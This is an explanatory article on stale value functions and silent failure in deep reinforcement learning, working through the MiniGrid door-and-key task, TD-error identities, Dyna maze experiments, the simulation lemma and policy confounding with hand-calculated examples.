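# Stale value functions and silent failure in deep reinforcement learning

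## What is a learned value function, and when is it out of date?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and people have used it to play board games and video games, run industrial heating and cooling, and control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

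Many of these agents learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from a given situation. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the agent's current environment matches the one it trained in. Engineers usually stop the learning once training ends, and Balloch (2024) points out in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* that most deep learning models therefore cannot adapt during deployment. If a door then jams or someone moves a key, the estimates stay the same even though the environment has changed. A *stale value function* (a descriptive label, not an established term) is one that was accurate for the training environment but is wrong for the current one.

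### The door-and-key task

MiniGrid is a library of small two-dimensional grid worlds that many researchers use for experiments, and one of its tasks, DoorKey, is enough to explain the problem. A wall with a locked door splits a square grid into two rooms. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square in the other room. The *Door Key* page of the Farama Foundation's official MiniGrid documentation lists four grid sizes from 5×5 to 16×16 tiles and seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this task.

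Researchers describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $P$ and, in many definitions, a discount factor $\gamma$. A *state* is a complete description of the situation. In DoorKey, it consists of the positions of the agent, walls, key, door and goal, the agent's heading, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. The *transition dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai et al., 2023) explains that MiniGrid's transitions are deterministic by default, so toggling the locked door with the key in hand always opens it.

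The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard formulation also assumes stationarity, meaning that $P$ and $R$ never change. A door that jams after training violates stationarity.

The agent receives an *observation* rather than the full state. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2021) describes the usual observation as an egocentric view of the 7×7 tiles in front of the agent, with no sight through walls or closed doors. Three numbers give each tile's object type, colour and state. The Farama Foundation documentation lists the door states as 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked, with no code for "jammed". Because so much is out of view, DoorKey is strictly a *partially observable* MDP, and Gumbsch and colleagues gave their agent a recurrent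 network, which can carry forward information from earlier steps, such as that the agent has picked up the key.

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent gets no reward for taking the key or unlocking the door. It receives $1 - 0.9t/T$ if it reaches the goal at step $t$, where $T$ is the step limit, and 0 if it runs out of time. With a limit of 640 steps, the reward is 0.97 for success at step 20, 0.55 at step 320, and 0.1 at step 640. Until the episode ends, the agent receives zero at every step, whether it is making progress or stuck.

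### How values spread back from the goal

With so little reward on the way, the agent needs some other measure of progress, and a value function supplies it. The quantity to estimate is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, sets how fast the weight falls off. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$, and the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties them together:

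$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s'), \qquad V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a)$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a reward of exactly 1 at the goal. Suppose the agent holds the key and faces the locked door with four actions to go: one toggle and three moves forward, the last of which lands on the goal. Just before that last move the value is 1. In the doorway it is 0.9, in front of the open door 0.81, and in front of the locked door 0.729. If the episode began ten actions before that, the starting value is 0.254. The numbers form a slope that rises towards the goal, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will climb it, by way of the key and the door. (With $\gamma = 0.99$, which Gumbsch and colleagues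 used, the slope is much gentler and the start is worth 0.88.)

An untrained network has no such slope. Training builds it out of the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Q-learning, the classic method, uses the highest $Q$ in the next state in place of $V(s')$ and the current $Q(s,a)$ in place of $V(s)$. It then moves $Q(s,a)$ by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent takes the same route each time. In the first successful episode, every TD error is zero until the final move, where it is 1, so only the estimate for that move changes. In the second, the move before it has an error of 0.9. The estimate at the locked door first becomes positive on the fourth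 success, and the estimate at the starting tile on the fourteenth. Real systems use smaller learning rates, and many pass value back over several steps at once, but value still spreads backward from the goal.

Once the values have converged, the temporal-difference errors are zero. For example, toggling the door gives an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0$. The value 0.729 summarises what followed a toggle in the past, but it contains no information about its dependence on a working door.

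Even a well-trained network is only right on average. MiniGrid's reward depends on the step count, which is not part of the observation, so the network has to average early and late arrivals into one value. The partial view has a similar effect. Many different states produce the same 7×7 picture, and the network can only output an average over them, weighted by how often each came up in training. Small errors are therefore normal in an unchanged environment, which makes it harder to use errors to detect a change.

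### Acting on values and acting on a policy

Whether an agent chooses actions directly from its value function depends on the algorithm. A deep Q-network, or DQN, outputs a $Q$ estimate for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training samples past transitions at random from a stored buffer and reduces the squared TD error. An older copy of the network estimates the value of the next state so that the target does not shift with every update. At the locked door, a DQN agent compares its estimates for the seven actions and toggles if the one for "toggle" is highest, even if those estimates are out of date.

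Actor-critic methods train an actor, which is the policy and outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates $V$. The critic's estimate serves as a baseline during training. The *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the average from that state, and each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic method, clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for any single update to change the policy too far. Gumbsch and colleagues trained their DoorKey agent this way, with separate small networks for the actor and critic on top of a shared memory.

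After training, the actor alone chooses the actions, so deleting the critic would not change the agent's behavior. A frozen PPO agent at a jammed door toggles because training, with the critic's help, made toggling likely there. A DQN agent may behave the same way, but its value estimates directly determine its actions. Someone who monitors a PPO agent's critic is therefore watching a by-product of training, not the cause of the agent's behavior.

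### Fixed and randomised layouts

What the network has to learn also depends on whether the puzzle changes between episodes. Most MiniGrid tasks generate a new room for every episode, according to the exploration paper *Rank the Episodes* (2021). Meyer, White and Machado (2023) turned this off in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* and kept the layout of their door-and-key task fixed, though they added a 10% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one. MiniHack, another suite of test environments, has one version of its key-and-door room in which the key, door and exit stay in place, and others in which their positions are random.

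If the key is always in the same corner during training, the network can learn that the corner is valuable without using the part of the observation that shows the key. If the key is then moved, the network may still assign the corner a high value. A network trained on random layouts had to use the key's position, so a key in a new spot is within the range of positions it trained on.

However, randomisation protects only against changes in features that varied during training. In ordinary DoorKey, the key of the right colour opens the door in every layout, so neither agent has encountered a door that the right key doesn't open.

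### Stale values and silent failure

After a sudden change, learned values can be too high or too low. Balloch sorts such changes by their effect on the best solution. A "barrier" makes it longer, as when a door that took one key now takes two, so the old values are too high. A "shortcut" makes it shorter, as when a locked door is now unlocked. The old values are then too low, and an agent that no longer explores may keep fetching a key it doesn't need. A "delta" changes the best solution but leaves its length about the same, as when a different key opens the door. The best achievable value then hardly changes, but the value of the old routine may drop to zero.

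In a *silent failure*, neither the agent nor its operator receives a sign that anything is wrong. Conditions in DoorKey are nearly ideal for one. The reward is zero at every step whether or not the agent is making progress, the observation has no code for a jam, and the part of the program that computed TD errors during training normally no longer runs. The first clear evidence is a reward of 0 when time runs out, which helps only if somebody is recording rewards. The shortcut is even harder to notice, because the agent collects the same reward as before and misses only the improvement it could have had.

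Researchers study parts of this problem under several names. Balloch uses *novelty* for a sudden change that nobody could anticipate and the agent has never seen. *Out-of-distribution detection* means judging how unlike the training data an input is, and its extension to dynamics does the same for sequences of inputs. Engineers use *model drift* when a deployed model fits its surroundings less and less well. *Policy confounding* is a correlation between observations and rewards that holds only while the agent keeps to its usual paths, and *goal misgeneralization* means that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. These concepts overlap but are not the same. Policy confounding, for instance, can cause a failure as soon as the agent leaves its usual paths, even if the environment's rules haven't changed.

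### Which changes make values stale

The broad term for any difference between the conditions of training and those of use is *distribution shift*, and it covers too much to be informative. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break it up by writing one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

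$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

These cover the state (which needs its own mechanism only at the start of an episode), the observation, the action as carried out, the transition and the reward. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one factor changes. A scene can look new without any shift, as when obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, the transition dynamics have shifted.

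The Bellman equation shows which of these factors directly affect the values. It includes the transition dynamics, the reward and the policy. A hardware fault that alters how the policy is carried out therefore changes the return this agent will get, but not the best possible return. The starting state and the observation mechanism are not in the equation, so changes to them cause harm through what the network has learned or the input it receives.

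| What changes | Door-and-key example | Effect on the learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Transition dynamics | The door jams | Stale wherever the expected route runs through the door; still right beyond it |
| Reward mechanism | The goal square stops paying | Stale, while a frozen policy that gets no reward as input acts exactly as before |
| Initial state | Someone moves the key or a wall before the episode starts | Often stale after training on one layout; usually sound if training varied the same feature |
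| Observation mechanism | The camera swaps left and right | Best achievable values unchanged, but the network assigns them to the wrong situations |
| Policy implementation | The agent runs on hardware with lower numerical precision | Best achievable values unchanged; estimates too high if rounding leads to worse actions |

A moved key is classed as an "initial state" shift because Wibowo and colleagues count any layout that is fixed at the start of an episode as part of the first state. The category depends partly on how the state is described. If the description included a hidden entry for "jammed", a door that was already stuck at the start would also be an initial-state shift. They also record whether a change happens between training and use, during ongoing interaction, or both. A door that jams halfway through a deployment involves both.

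The amount of harm depends on which part changes. Wibowo and colleagues revisited published results for a PPO policy that controlled a simulated running robot and was not trained further during the test. Its return was 5,751 in normal conditions. Random noise on the observations cut it to 901, and noise of the same nominal size on the actions, which counts as a change in transition dynamics, cut it to 3,790. These results don't establish a general ranking, because the same amount of noise may disturb observations and actions to different degrees.

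One experiment ran agents in a 30×30 gridworld for 250 episodes, changed one factor, and then ran 150 more. Adaptation was scored from 0 to 1. When static obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84, its best result across the five changes tested, while PPO scored 0.39, its worst. Each score averages only five runs, which varied widely. More importantly, these agents kept learning after the change, so the scores measure recovery, whereas a frozen agent cannot revise its values. Still, the ranking of the methods depended on which factor changed, which undercuts any general claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift".

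Two changes can also mask each other. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" in 70% of starts, so a monitor that counted only first observations would detect no change. The change can become detectable once the agent moves and the view shifts the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of working out from such data which factor has changed.

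## What happens, step by step, when a door jams and the values stay the same?

The effect of a jammed door is easiest to follow in a corridor small enough to calculate by hand. An agent stands at a junction, J, with two routes to a goal. Route A takes five steps and runs through a door (J, c, d, door, e, goal). Route B takes nine steps and avoids the door. The door needs no key and opens when the agent walks into it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

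From J, the agent has five steps to go, so the reward is discounted by 0.9 four times and $V(J) = 0.9^4 = 0.6561$. The values rise along the route, to 0.729 at c, 0.81 at d, 0.9 in the doorway and 1 at e. All the estimates are correct at this point, and a trained agent always takes route A because route B has a lower value, $Q(J,B) = 0.9^8 \approx 0.4305$.

Then the door jams, but it looks the same as before. The agent walks from J through c to d, pushes forward, and doesn't move. Its next observation is identical to the last one. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so the agent keeps pushing and stays at d until somebody stops it or the time runs out.

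| Position | Stored estimate | What the frozen agent will get | Best achievable after the jam | TD error on the next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.4305 | 0 |
| c | 0.7290 | 0 | 0.3874 | 0 |
| d | 0.8100 | 0 | 0.3487 | −0.081 |
| Doorway | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | 0 |
| e | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 |

At d the estimate is 0.81 and the true return is 0. The agent could still earn 0.3487 by walking back to J and taking route B, eleven steps in all. So the jam itself accounts for 0.4613 of the error, and the agent loses the other 0.3487 by acting on the old values. The estimates for the doorway and for e are still right, but the agent can no longer reach either one.

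Some randomness in the policy helps only a little. A PPO agent often samples its actions from a set of probabilities, so it will occasionally turn back. Suppose it picks the unusual move 1% of the time at each square. To get away directly, it must turn back at d, turn back again at c and then choose route B at J, which has a one-in-a-million chance. If it turns back only once, it will almost certainly walk straight to the door again. A recurrent network carries some trace of the earlier bumps, but if no door ever jammed in training, it had no chance to learn what a long row of bumps means.

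### The error that each bump produces

Nobody has to open the door to find out that something is wrong. The temporal-difference error of a single bump is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.81 = -0.081$$

The agent starts the step on a square valued at 0.81 and ends it on the same square with no reward. According to the old values, it should have ended the step in the doorway, where the estimate is 0.9.

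Each bump gives the same −0.081, which is only a tenth of the real error in the estimate. But with later bumps discounted, the series adds up to exactly the missing amount:

$$-0.081 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{-0.081}{0.1} = -0.81$$

This holds in general. Take any fixed value function $V$, let the agent follow its policy from state $s_0$, and write $\delta_k$ for the TD error at step $k$. Multiply each error by $\gamma^k$ and add up the first $n$ of them. The term $+\gamma V(s_1)$ from the first error cancels the term $-\gamma V(s_1)$ from the second, and so on down the line, until only the two ends remain:

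$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \delta_k = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{k+1} + \gamma^n V(s_n) - V(s_0)$$

As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n V(s_n)$ shrinks to nothing, because $V$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The sum of rewards becomes the return. Averaging over everything that might happen in the present environment gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \delta_k\right] = V^{\pi}_{\text{now}}(s_0) - V(s_0)$$

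where $V^{\pi}_{\text{now}}$ is the true value of the agent's policy in the environment as it is now. In other words, the discounted sum of expected TD errors equals the true value minus the stale one. The cancellation needs $V$ to stay the same throughout, so the identity is exact for frozen weights and only approximate for an agent that learns as it goes.

The identity implies that if the stored value is wrong for the policy the agent actually follows, at least one expected TD error on its path must differ from zero. That error may come late, though. The estimate at J is stale from the moment the door jams, but an agent that starts there makes its first two moves exactly as it did in training, with errors of zero. The first nonzero error occurs at d. The errors from the bumps, discounted by the two steps it took to get there, add up to $0.81 \times (-0.81) = -0.6561$, which is equal in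 size to $V(J)$.

Individual errors can also be very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate at d would be 0.9801 and each bump would give an error of only −0.0098, although the estimate is now wrong by more than before. A discount factor close to 1 spreads the same mistake over many steps, and a discrepancy of about 0.01 could easily go unnoticed among a network's ordinary errors. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. If one passage becomes slower and another faster, the errors may add up to zero from the starting square while values along the way are wrong.

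### What continued learning would do

Suppose the agent goes on with Q-learning at a learning rate of 0.1. After every bump it moves its estimate for "forward" at d by a tenth of the TD error. As long as forward is still the best-looking action, that means

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1 \times (0.9\,Q - Q) = 0.99\,Q$$

so the value shrinks by 1% a bump. The alternative at d is to step back to c, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.6561$ by the old estimates. After 20 bumps forward stands at 0.6625 and still wins. After 21 it stands at 0.6559, and the agent turns back for the first time.

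At c, the agent turns back toward the door, because the old estimate for going forward is 0.729, against 0.5905 for going back to J. The value of d has fallen, so this move has a TD error of −0.1385, which lowers the estimate for going forward at c to 0.7151. The agent now moves back and forth in the corridor, and the value estimates there fall a little with every step. It will try route B only when the estimate for route A at J has fallen below 0.4305. Balloch describes the same sequence for a door whose key has changed. The agent starts to explore only after the estimated value of standing in front of the door has fallen below that of other places.

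How soon the agent turns back depends mostly on the learning rate. It first turns back after 211 bumps at a rate of 0.01, and after 5 at a rate of 0.5. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) uses this idea in MORPHIN, a method that raises the learning rate when TD errors are high. In the paper's experiments, the ordinary Q-learning agent kept its learning rate fixed and explored less as training went on. After later changes it stayed with its obsolete policy, and its performance collapsed and did not recover. So an agent may be stuck for a long time even if it can still learn.

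A frozen agent never makes this repair, because no part of the program uses the TD error to update the weights. After a thousand bumps, its estimate is still 0.81.

### An improvement that the agent never finds

A jam makes the old values too high, and a learning agent eventually corrects them because it keeps choosing the overvalued actions and seeing their results. When values are too low, the agent avoids the actions that would correct them. Suppose the door works, but a wall panel next to J has opened and the goal is now only three steps away through the gap. In training, moving into that panel left the agent at J, so the estimated value of the move is $0.9 \times 0.6561 = 0.5905$. The true value is now 0.81, but because 0.5905 is less than 0.6561, the agent keeps taking route A and never tries the panel.

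Every step of route A goes as expected, so every TD error is zero. The identity correctly gives a difference of zero, because this policy still earns 0.6561. The stored values are stale only as estimates of the best return an agent could achieve, which the TD errors don't measure here.

More than thirty years ago, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested both kinds of change in small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. His agents used an architecture called Dyna, in which an agent records what each action did and, between real steps, practises on imagined steps drawn from this record. They took ten imagined steps for every real one. Dyna-AHC kept its policy separate from its value function, much like a modern actor-critic agent. Dyna-Q− and Dyna-Q+ each stored a single table of $Q$ values instead, and Dyna-Q+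 also received a bonus for trying actions that it had neglected.

In the blocking maze, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path before Sutton closed it and opened a longer one. On average over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC received almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. All three agents were still learning during this time. Sutton cautiously concluded that the Dyna-Q design seems easier to adapt to a changing environment. Even 800 steps is a long time in a small maze, given that the Dyna-Q agents also took ten simulated steps for each real one.

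After the agents had spent 3,000 steps on a long path in the shortcut maze, Sutton opened a shorter one and left the old path intact. Only Dyna-Q+ found it. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent still had a wall recorded where the opening now was, so practicing more on imagined steps only strengthened its preference for the old path. Occasional random moves don't solve this either, because a shortcut usually takes several unusual moves in the right order.

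The bonus treats an action's reward as though it were $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ higher, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that place and $\kappa$ is a small constant. In the corridor, the move into the panel starts 0.0656 below route A in value. With $\kappa = 0.001$, and ignoring the bonuses that build up on other moves, it would overtake route A after about 4,300 steps. The agent would then walk into the panel and find the gap. Because Dyna also passes the bonus back through its imagined steps, an agent can plan a trip to a distant wall that it has not tested for a long time.

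Most walls stay where they are, and each time the agent tests one it wastes a few steps. Dyna-Q+ earned reward slightly more slowly than the method it was compared with before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run in a maze that never changes. He suggested using a second learning process to match the size of the bonus to how changeable the environment is. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, later derived bonuses from an explicit statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compared the result with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

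Much larger systems have the same difficulty. Balloch made a pool of lava harmless, which opened a shorter way to the goal, and let the agents keep learning. DreamerV2, which trains its policy entirely inside a learned neural model of the environment, did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. According to Balloch, its model kept predicting harm from the lava. The old path still led to the goal, so the agent collected no experience that would have corrected the prediction. A PPO agent did find the shortcut, because small variations in its behaviour occasionally took it across the lava, but it took more than 25,000 steps to react at all.

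A frozen agent is worse off than any of these. A random move might carry it through the gap once, but the agent would learn nothing from that and would take route A again next time.

### How wrong can a value become?

The corridor is only one case. The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), gives a general limit on the damage that a change in the dynamics can do. Researchers mostly use it to judge how far they can trust a learned model of an environment, but it applies just as well to one environment before and after a change.

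The version in Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P^\pi_s$ be the probabilities of the possible next states when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $\hat P^\pi_s$ be the same after the change. Suppose that for every state and every policy

$$\lVert P^\pi_s - \hat P^\pi_s \rVert_1 \le \epsilon_T$$

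and that expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. The symbol on the left is the $L_1$ norm, which here means adding up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. Then for every state and policy

$$\lvert V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s \rvert \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When the door jams, the probability of reaching the doorway falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of ending up in square d rises from 0 to 1, so $\epsilon_T = 2$, the highest possible value. The rewards have not changed, so $\epsilon_R = 0$. The bound is therefore $0.9 \times 2 / (2 \times 0.01) = 90$, while the true error is 0.81. Discounted rewards of at most 1 can never add up to more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so a bound of 90 does not rule out any possible error.

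Lobel and Parr found where the slack comes from. The usual proof allows a fraction of the probability to go astray at every step, as if the total could exceed 100%. They kept track instead of the overlap, meaning the probability that both environments still assign to the same states. At worst, each step preserves a fraction $\omega = 1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it. Written with $\omega$ and over a common denominator, their bound is

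$$\lvert V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s \rvert \le \frac{\gamma(1-\omega) + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\omega)}$$

For the door, $\omega$ is 0 and the bound is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. This bound is ten times tighter but still useless, because no policy in the corridor can earn more than 1.

A better proof cannot lower the bound of 9, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives none. The change sends the agent from the first state to the second, so the value falls by 9, from 10 to 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) interprets the result to mean that progress has to come from the objective used to train a model, not from tighter analysis.

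The bound gives little information about one door because it ignores the two facts that matter most, how many states have changed and where the rewards are. It uses only the worst state, so $\epsilon_T$ is the same for one jammed door as for a building in which every door leads to the wrong room. If a door sticks one time in ten, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.2, the original bound is 9 and the tight bound is 4.74. But the true value at d falls only from 0.81 to 0.801, since the agent just pushes again and loses about a tenth of a step on average.

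An exact version of the lemma puts the missing facts back. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, states it as an equation. With the working door as the old environment and the jammed door as the new one, it reads

$$Q^\pi_{\text{old}} - Q^\pi_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P^\pi_{\text{new}})^{-1}(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})\,V^\pi_{\text{old}}$$

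The right-hand part, $\gamma(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})V^\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the immediate drop in value at each changed transition. At the door it is $0.9 \times (0.9 - 0.81) = 0.081$. The inverse matrix gives the discounted number of times the agent will make each move from now on. An agent that bumps into the door forever makes $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ discounted attempts, so the total drop in value is $10 \times 0.081 = 0.81$. This is the TD-error identity in matrix form, with the sign reversed. The same jam does no harm to a policy that never uses the door, because the number of attempts is zero.

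In practice, nobody knows $P_{\text{new}}$ in advance. As a compromise, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a second form of the lemma, which averages the model's error over data that some policy has collected and adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the one that collected the data. This suits a door on the agent's daily route much better than a worst case over all states. But the data have to come from the present environment, and records from before the jam contain only successful passages.

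### What keeps the failure silent

The agent at d is wrong by a large amount and produces a nonzero TD error at every step. A person watching it would notice at once. If nobody is watching, the failure stays silent only if three conditions hold together.

**Sparse reward.** Bumping into the jammed door gives a reward of 0, and so does every correct step before the goal. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) introduces two test environments that show the difference between sparse and more frequent rewards. In one, a MiniGrid task, the agent must pick up one of two boxes, and the correct box switches at set times without any signal. In the other, the agent must land a spacecraft on one of several pads, and its observations also don't show when the target changes. But the lander receives small rewards along the way that depend on the target's position, so the reward reveals the switch fairly quickly.

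A penalty can also reveal that the values are out of date. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Dyna-Q agent in a gridworld with an open gate, then closed the gate for the start of the test. The agent followed its old path and hit the gate on the second step. The penalty was 50 points for a collision and 1 for an ordinary step, so the failure was easy to detect. The researchers also tried a simple safety shield that replaces a dangerous action with "stop". In a second gridworld, with new obstacles across the learned path, the shielded agent stopped in front of them and stayed there, losing 1 point per step, the same as if it had been walking normally. The shield prevented the collision but also removed the clearest sign that the values were out of date. The remaining sign was a total reward that fell lower than usual,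 which someone could detect only if the totals were being recorded.

Neither a learning agent nor a frozen one reports a fault when the door jams, but the learning agent's behaviour changes. It turns round after 21 bumps, and an engineer could see in a log that its value estimates had drifted from their old levels. The frozen agent's estimates stay exactly where they were when training finished.

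**Nothing compares expectation with outcome.** The TD error at the door exists only if some part of the program calculates it. Calculating it doesn't require changing the weights, so in principle an operator could keep the policy frozen and still compute the TD error of −0.081 at every bump. This wouldn't reveal the opened panel, because every TD error along route A is zero.

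## Why does a changed environment still look familiar to the network?

The remaining condition for a silent failure is that the change in the environment does not alter any part of the input that the network learned to use, so the frozen agent behaves as before. This can happen in three ways. The observation may be identical while its consequences have changed. It may differ only in a part that the network ignores. Or the change may lie outside the agent's view.

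The jammed door looks the same as a working one in any single observation. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, treat this as one way an observation can be incomplete, because it does not show a change in the dynamics. In the corridor from the previous section, though, pushing forward at d never left the agent at d while the door worked. The agent therefore receives evidence of the change, but that evidence is spread over two observations and an action, so a network that takes one observation at a time cannot use it.

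A limited view hides other changes. *BabyAI* (2018), a paper on a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, says the agent's 7×7 view includes its own tile. In the 16×16 version of DoorKey, the agent therefore sees at most 49 of the 256 tiles at a time. If someone moves the goal while the door is closed, the move doesn't affect the agent's input until the door opens.

Even an agent that reacts perfectly loses return if it discovers a change late. Suppose the jam in the corridor switched on a red lamp that is visible only from d. The agent would walk from J to d, see the lamp, walk back and take route B, for a discounted return of $0.9^{12} \approx 0.282$. If the lamp were visible from J, the agent would take route B at once and get 0.4305, so the limited view reduces its achievable return by about a third.

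### Policy confounding

If the input changes and the output doesn't, the fault lies in what the network has learned, not in the sensors or the view. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) traces this failure to the agent's own policy. In one of its examples, a robot fetches coffee from one room and copies from another. It can reach the coffee machine through a direct corridor or, more slowly, through the printer room. The robot always takes the corridor for coffee, so during training it enters the printer room only when somebody wants copies. When the corridor is later blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper instead of coffee. Its input still included the coffee order, but the network had learned to ignore the order in that room.

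Suau and colleagues call this effect *policy confounding* and the ability to cope with it *out-of-trajectory generalization*. The longer route was always available and the rules of the printer room never changed, whereas a wet floor would be new to the robot. This matters for stale values because a jammed door can force an agent off its usual path. If the agent gets away from the door, it may reach squares where its network relies on a correlation that no longer holds.

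The Key2Door task shows the mechanism in its simplest form. In the version used in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the agent moves left or right along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent observes its location and one bit indicating whether it has the key. It receives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for reaching the door without the key, and −0.01 for each step.

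Every training episode starts at location 2. A competent agent goes left for the key and then right to the door, so it always has the key by the time it gets to location 6. The location then gives the same information as the key bit, so the network can ignore the bit without losing any reward. In the test, the agent starts at location 6 without the key. An agent that relies on location alone moves right to the door and gets no reward.

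The learned value is wrong there too. By Suau's figures, the value of location 6, averaged over visits with and without the key, is 0.994 for a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time. Without the key, the best action is going back left, which is worth 0.759, and moving right is worth 0. The learned value was an accurate average over the states the agent used to visit. It is not strictly stale, since the environment's rules are the same as in training.

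### When can a network safely drop a variable?

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a list of variables, such as location and key. If the current observation is not enough to predict what comes next, the list includes past observations and actions. A *state representation* $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest, so it treats states that match on the kept variables as one. The set $\{s\}^\Phi$ contains all states that match $s$ on the kept variables.

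A representation is *Markov* if, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every action $a$,

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a), \qquad \sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^\Phi} P(s'' \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

The variables kept in the representation are enough to predict the reward and their own next values. The representation is *minimal* if removing any of these variables would lose this property. In Key2Door, the minimal representation consists of location and key.

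A representation is *π-Markov* if the same two conditions hold for the states that policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail elsewhere. For an agent that always follows the best route in Key2Door, location alone is enough from location 3 onward on the way to the door. An agent that never moved would need no variables.

The difference between the two definitions is the difference between observing a situation and creating it. Causal inference has a notation for this, the *do-operator*. $R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)$ is the reward in those states matching $\Phi(s)$ that the policy actually visits. $R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$ is what happens if someone sets the kept variables to these values by hand, which brings in every matching state, visited or not. A policy confounds a representation if, for some states and some action,

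$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a) \neq \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

An agent that walks to location 6 on its usual route and moves right earns 1. If someone places the agent at location 6 instead, the same move earns 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent has the key. The policy therefore confounds the location-only representation.

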